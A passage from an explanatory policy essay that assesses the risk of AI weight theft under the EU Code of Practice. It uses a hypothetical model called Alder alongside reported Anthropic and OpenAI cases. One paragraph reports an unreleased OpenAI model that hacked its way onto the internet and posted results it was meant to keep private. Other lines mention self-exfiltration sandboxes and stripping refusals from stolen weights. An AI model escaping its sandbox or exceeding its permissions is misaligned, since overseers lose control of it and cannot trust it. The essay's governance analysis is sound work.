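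Rescorla's point about open models works differently. If an open model already gave an amateur 90% of the help that a stolen Alder would, the added harm from theft would fall from 100 to about 10, and the hosted service would add less too. Alder's total could then be well under 2, and its developer could justify releasing it. The danger to the public would be no smaller, since most of it would come from the open model. A developer that relies on this argument should say that its estimate covers only the harm Alder adds.

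Rescorla's claim is strongest for skilled users, while the concern about Alder is a user with only basic laboratory training. That person may be worse at jailbreaking, and account checks and bans could also stop them. But Rescorla expects well-funded attackers without AI expertise to manage with open models, so a lack of skill doesn't fully protect against misuse. He accepts that these attackers would have to supply their own computing power and would get slightly worse results than the best closed models give. That gap matters if open models still lack the skill that makes Alder dangerous, because stealing Alder's weights would give an attacker that skill.

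A developer can test how far he is right. It can pay people with the relevant level of skill to try to get Alder's help through the hosted service, and compare their results with those of a similar group using the version without safeguards. If the first group does nearly as well, $h$ is close to the harm from a stolen copy, and the developer should revise its estimate of $h$ before spending more time estimating the chance of theft.

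Rescorla recommends concentrating on the consequences of misuse, because some misuse will happen whatever developers do. For a biological attack, that could mean checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA, or faster detection of outbreaks. If such measures stopped half of the attacks that Alder might otherwise enable, they would halve both $h$ and $s$, and therefore the total risk, whatever the value of $p$. The total would fall from 6 to 3, from 21 to 10.5 at a 20% chance of theft, and from 101 to 50.5 under the theft assumption. Alder's developer can't put these measures in place by itself, and it should count them only if they already exist and work.

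## Deciding whether to proceed when protection falls short

Suppose Alder's filters and account checks work well, but a red team has just copied a dummy version of the weights out of a rented data centre. The developer raises its estimate of the chance of theft to 20% a year, which puts the total risk at 21 in 100,000, above the limit of 10. The hosted service accounts for only 1 of the 21.

Measure 4.2 of the EU *Code of Practice* lets a signatory develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This decision covers both theft and misuse of the hosted service, so a signatory with sound safeguards must still meet the requirement. If the risk is too high, or will foreseeably become too high soon, the signatory must act before it proceeds. It can restrict the model's availability, withdraw or recall it, and add safeguards or weight protection. It must then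 repeat the assessment.

### What holding the model back would achieve

Taking Alder off the market would remove the risk from the hosted service but leave the weights where they are, so the total risk would fall only from 21 to 20 percentage points. The developer can reduce the risk further by changing where it keeps copies of the weights. Suppose 12 of the 20 points come from copies in the rented data centre and the other 8 from copies in the developer's own building.

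| Decision | Chance of theft in a year | Risk through the service | Total, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 20% | 1 | 21 |
| Close the service, leave the copies | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| Close the service, delete the rented copies | 8% | 0 | 8 |
| Delete the rented copies, run the service from its own building | 8% | 1 | 9 |
| Delete every copy | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Moving the service achieves nearly as much as closing it, and customers keep the product. But a total of 9 leaves little room for the safety margin that the EU Code requires. If the developer adds a fifth to the chance of theft to provide that margin, Alder's total is 10.6 with the service running and 9.6 with it closed, so closing the service would determine whether Alder stays within the limit.

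Pausing development has a similar limit, since a thief can copy weights from an idle server. A pause reduces the chance of theft if the developer uses it to delete spare copies, or to encrypt the rest and lock away the keys.

### Protection that grows with the model

Measure 6.2 allows a signatory to introduce the listed security measures in stages as its model becomes more capable. Measure 4.2 still applies, so a developer can keep working on Alder while it improves its security only if the risk is acceptable at every stage.

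Staging makes sense early in training. If thieves could do only a tenth as much harm with a half-trained Alder, a 20% chance of theft would add 2 in 100,000 to the risk instead of 20 in 100,000, and the developer could reasonably continue with its present security. That reasoning no longer applies once Alder can help an amateur make a pathogen.

Security projects can take longer than training, so the developer has to plan ahead. Measure 1.1 requires a signatory's safety framework to estimate when the signatory will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached, and to outline the protection each tier needs. Suppose Alder 2 is expected to reach the next tier in six months, but the necessary protection will take nine. The developer knows in advance that the protection will be three months late, and it can start the security work sooner, slow the training or move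 it to a better-guarded site. If it does none of these, it will struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the shortfall.

The forecast may also be wrong, and a model could gain a dangerous ability between two of the lighter tests that a signatory runs during development. The signatory can guard against this by adding the next stage of protection before the tests show a need for it.

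### Use inside the company before release

Measure 4.2 also covers a model that only the developer's staff use, because the glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or anyone else. Theft is a serious concern at this stage, when researchers may be using versions without guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* also raises the possibility that a malicious insider could get a well-behaved AI to hand its own weights to a foreign government.

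The EU Code's rule that risk must be acceptable applies before a model goes on the market, but the full risk assessment and the Model Report aren't due until then. If Alder's developer used the model in its own laboratories for a year and never sold it, it would have to judge the risk acceptable throughout, but the AI Office might never receive a Model Report. The AI Office would see the developer's general framework, which describes the process for such decisions.

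OpenAI's account of its process is narrower than Measure 4.2. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the EU Code, applies risk assessment to models deployed externally and, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, "in some cases internally". That wording doesn't obviously cover the theft of an unreleased model's weights. An assessor would want to know whether a failure to protect the weights could stop internal work.

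California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to explain their approach to internal use and to review whether their mitigations are adequate when they decide to use a model "extensively internally". According to Transformer, neither law sets a minimum standard for those mitigations. In California, the largest developers also report on internal risks, normally every three months, to an emergency office where a single adviser reviews the assessments. Companies successfully opposed a plan to publish the reports, and the office can't order a developer to stop using a model.

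Developers therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to stop internal work. OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after it hacked its way onto the internet and posted benchmark results that it was supposed to keep private. No law required the withdrawal. The company improved the model's safeguards and put it back into internal use, and it disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

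### Anthropic's paired standard

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is a clear example of treating safeguards and weight protection as a single condition. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the standard aims to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to keep anyone from obtaining the weights illicitly. Anthropic's policy required both for a model that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, which was the concern with Opus 4.

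Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need this protection, but it couldn't rule that out, and its policy treated the two cases the same way. It had considered the same step for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but decided that model didn't need it and used the time to prepare. For deployment, it added classifiers that block a narrow class of requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For security, it reported more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

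Staging should produce this order of events, with protection arriving before proof of the danger. However, Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to withstand. A company that sets its own standard can close a gap either by improving its security or by lowering the standard, so an assessor should check which it did.

The policy in force at the time, version 2.2, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, so good filters alone wouldn't have justified releasing a dangerous model with badly guarded weights. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened the pledge to pause, with competition given as the reason.

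*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and that earlier versions had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have believed Anthropic was committing to pause on its own, and that this was Anthropic's fault. A critic in the comments calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", because the company could have stated the condition at the start.

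The critic seems right about the effect on a risk assessment. In 2025, an assessor could treat the pledge as a reason to expect Anthropic to stop if its security fell short. Now the assessor also has to predict what competitors will do and how Anthropic will respond. Because Anthropic has signed the EU Code, Measure 4.2 still applies to it, and that measure has no exception for competitors' behaviour.

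### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI faced this question with Astra, a model still in development, when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet these controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

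OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, gives more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and said the cost and delay to its research were great.

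It's debatable whether the partial pause satisfied OpenAI's own rule. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August the company was still defining its stronger requirements while some Astra work continued. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't yet apply because it hadn't rated Astra Critical, only failed to rule it out. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as past a threshold in that situation.

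OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, and by 1 September it had rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users or through its own unauthorised actions. The first could include theft, since a thief is a malicious user, but the protections OpenAI describes against misuse are refusals, classifiers, monitoring and tighter rules for risky accounts. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, but a thief with the weights could remove most of this refusal behaviour with further training.

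OpenAI may have assessed theft without publishing the result. Its announcements show that a developer will stop internal work when its security isn't good enough to contain a model. They're weaker evidence that a developer would stop because outsiders might steal the model, since weight protection was only one item on the August list and doesn't appear in the September argument for release.

Alder's developer could still use the method. It could allow work to continue on the servers that meet its requirements and stop it on those that don't, which would interrupt less work than halting everything. To reduce the risk of theft, it would also have to remove the weights from the servers where work had stopped.

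### The argument from competition

Anthropic defends conditional commitments by arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones, and that safety would then suffer. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

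The argument has some force when applied to weight protection. Suppose a rival is building a model as dangerous as Alder and has a 40% chance of losing its weights within a year. If Alder's developer pauses, the rival carries on, and thieves still have a 40% chance of getting such a model. The developer has lost a lot by pausing and done little to stop a determined thief from getting a dangerous model.

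If another developer's model has a 40% chance of being stolen and Alder goes ahead too, with a 20% chance, the chance that thieves get at least one of the two models rises to 52%, assuming the thefts are independent. To justify the extra 12 points, Alder has to claim that staying in the race reduces the danger by more in some other way, for example through its safety research or its influence on regulation. That may be true, but Alder has an obvious interest in believing it, and every competitor can make the same claim.

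Theft also undermines the argument that a company must keep up in order to stay ahead of less careful developers, because proceeding with poorly protected weights may let one of them catch up. This objection is strongest when the likely thief is a state with its own AI companies, and weaker when it is a gang that would use the model for extortion.

Another problem with OpenAI's clause about rivals is that a competitor's dangerous, weakly filtered model is a poor reason to relax the protection of Alder's weights. If the competitor sells access to such a model, people may have less need to attack Alder's filters, which would lower the extra risk from Alder's hosted service. But the competitor can repair its filters or withdraw its model next month, and nobody can withdraw a stolen copy of Alder.

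A rule that covered every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing. Measure 4.2 does so among signatories, although each sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and could make them lenient. Non-signatories that sell in the EU have the same duties under the AI Act but haven't accepted Measure 4.2, and those that stay out of the EU market are bound by neither.

### When the weights have gone

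If somebody steals Alder's weights, its developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. Measure 9.3 also covers incidents in which the signatory suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood", so the developer can't wait for proof. The glossary's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer, so an intruder who opened the files without copying them would also trigger the duty to report.

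The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, and what the developer has done or recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the related risks. The developer can't retrieve a stolen copy, so it would probably rely on "if possible" to close the case.

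Measure 7.6 then requires Alder to update the Model Report, and Measure 1.2 requires a new full assessment. The theft has now happened, so its total is 101. Closing the hosted service would lower the total to 100.

Taken literally, Measure 4.2 would still require the developer to close the service. Alder's risk includes what the thieves do with it, since "use" covers other people's use, and no security measure can bring the total back below the limit. The developer could reasonably object that closing the service would hurt its customers and protect almost nobody. The EU Code doesn't address this case, and the AI Office could decide it by considering how much risk the hosted service adds. The developer would gain more by applying what it learned from the theft to Alder 2, which may be in the same building the weights were stolen from.

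Near misses and serious incidents involving "a similar model" are grounds for updating a Model Report, so Alder's developer may also have to reconsider its own estimate when a rival's comparable model is stolen, though it can do so only if it learns of the theft.

### Models weaker than an open one

Commitment 6 exempts a model from all these security duties if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption rests on marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it. A thief gains nothing from stealing a model if he can download a better one, and the money spent on guarding the weaker one would do more good elsewhere.

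The exemption could apply to many models soon after their release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. If that held for Alder's dangerous ability, thieves would have four months to steal the model and at most four months to use it before open models caught up. With a 5% yearly chance of theft, theft would add about 0.6 in 100,000 to the risk, compared with 5 in 100,000 over a full year.

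Open models may take much longer to catch up on a particular dangerous capability. Suppose their developers filter virology out of the training data, and it takes three years for an open model to match Alder's ability to help with pathogens. On the earlier figures, theft would add about 29 in 100,000 over those three years, about fifty times as much. Meanwhile, an open model could have overtaken Alder at mathematics, coding and nearly everything else, and the developer could call Alder inferior and stop guarding it.

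The lag may also start from the wrong date. If Epoch's figure runs from one release to the next, it leaves out the months when the developer had the closed model before releasing it. With a four-month lag, a model that spent six months inside the company before launch would have been worth stealing for about ten months.

The EU Code doesn't define "inferior". Its glossary says only that such comparisons are between single versions of models. So a developer can't call Alder inferior because one open model is better at biology and another is better at hacking, even though a thief could download both. The glossary doesn't specify whether the comparison should use Alder with its refusals intact or removed.

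The drafters' test for a "similarly safe or safer" model uses benchmarks for the specific risk as well as for general ability, so they evidently knew how to require a separate comparison for each risk. A developer could argue that the drafters chose not to require one here, so an overall comparison is enough.

The exemption probably requires the closed model to be inferior in every ability that matters for a systemic risk. It refers to "capabilities" in the plural, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. The exemption also applies only to Commitment 6, so theft remains part of the assessment if stealing Alder would still help an amateur make a pathogen. Measure 4.2 would then prevent the developer from proceeding until it had dealt with that risk.

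Even for a model that is weaker in every respect than a publicly available one, the exemption covers more than its reasoning justifies. Commitment 6 includes sandboxes to keep a model from copying itself out, and checks for tampering with training data. A weaker model can still damage its developer's systems from inside, whether or not a better one is public. A developer that uses the exemption should keep those measures.

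A leak could trigger the exemption too. Signatories must protect a model until its weights "are made publicly available for download", and the text doesn't specify by whom. If an insider posted Alder online, its developer could plausibly argue that its duty to protect Alder had ended, and other companies could claim the exemption for any model weaker than Alder. Ending the duty to protect Alder would be sensible, since there would be nothing left to protect. But the other companies would be relaxing their protections because of one developer's failure, and they should at least confirm that the leaked copy works and can still be downloaded before they rely on the exemption.
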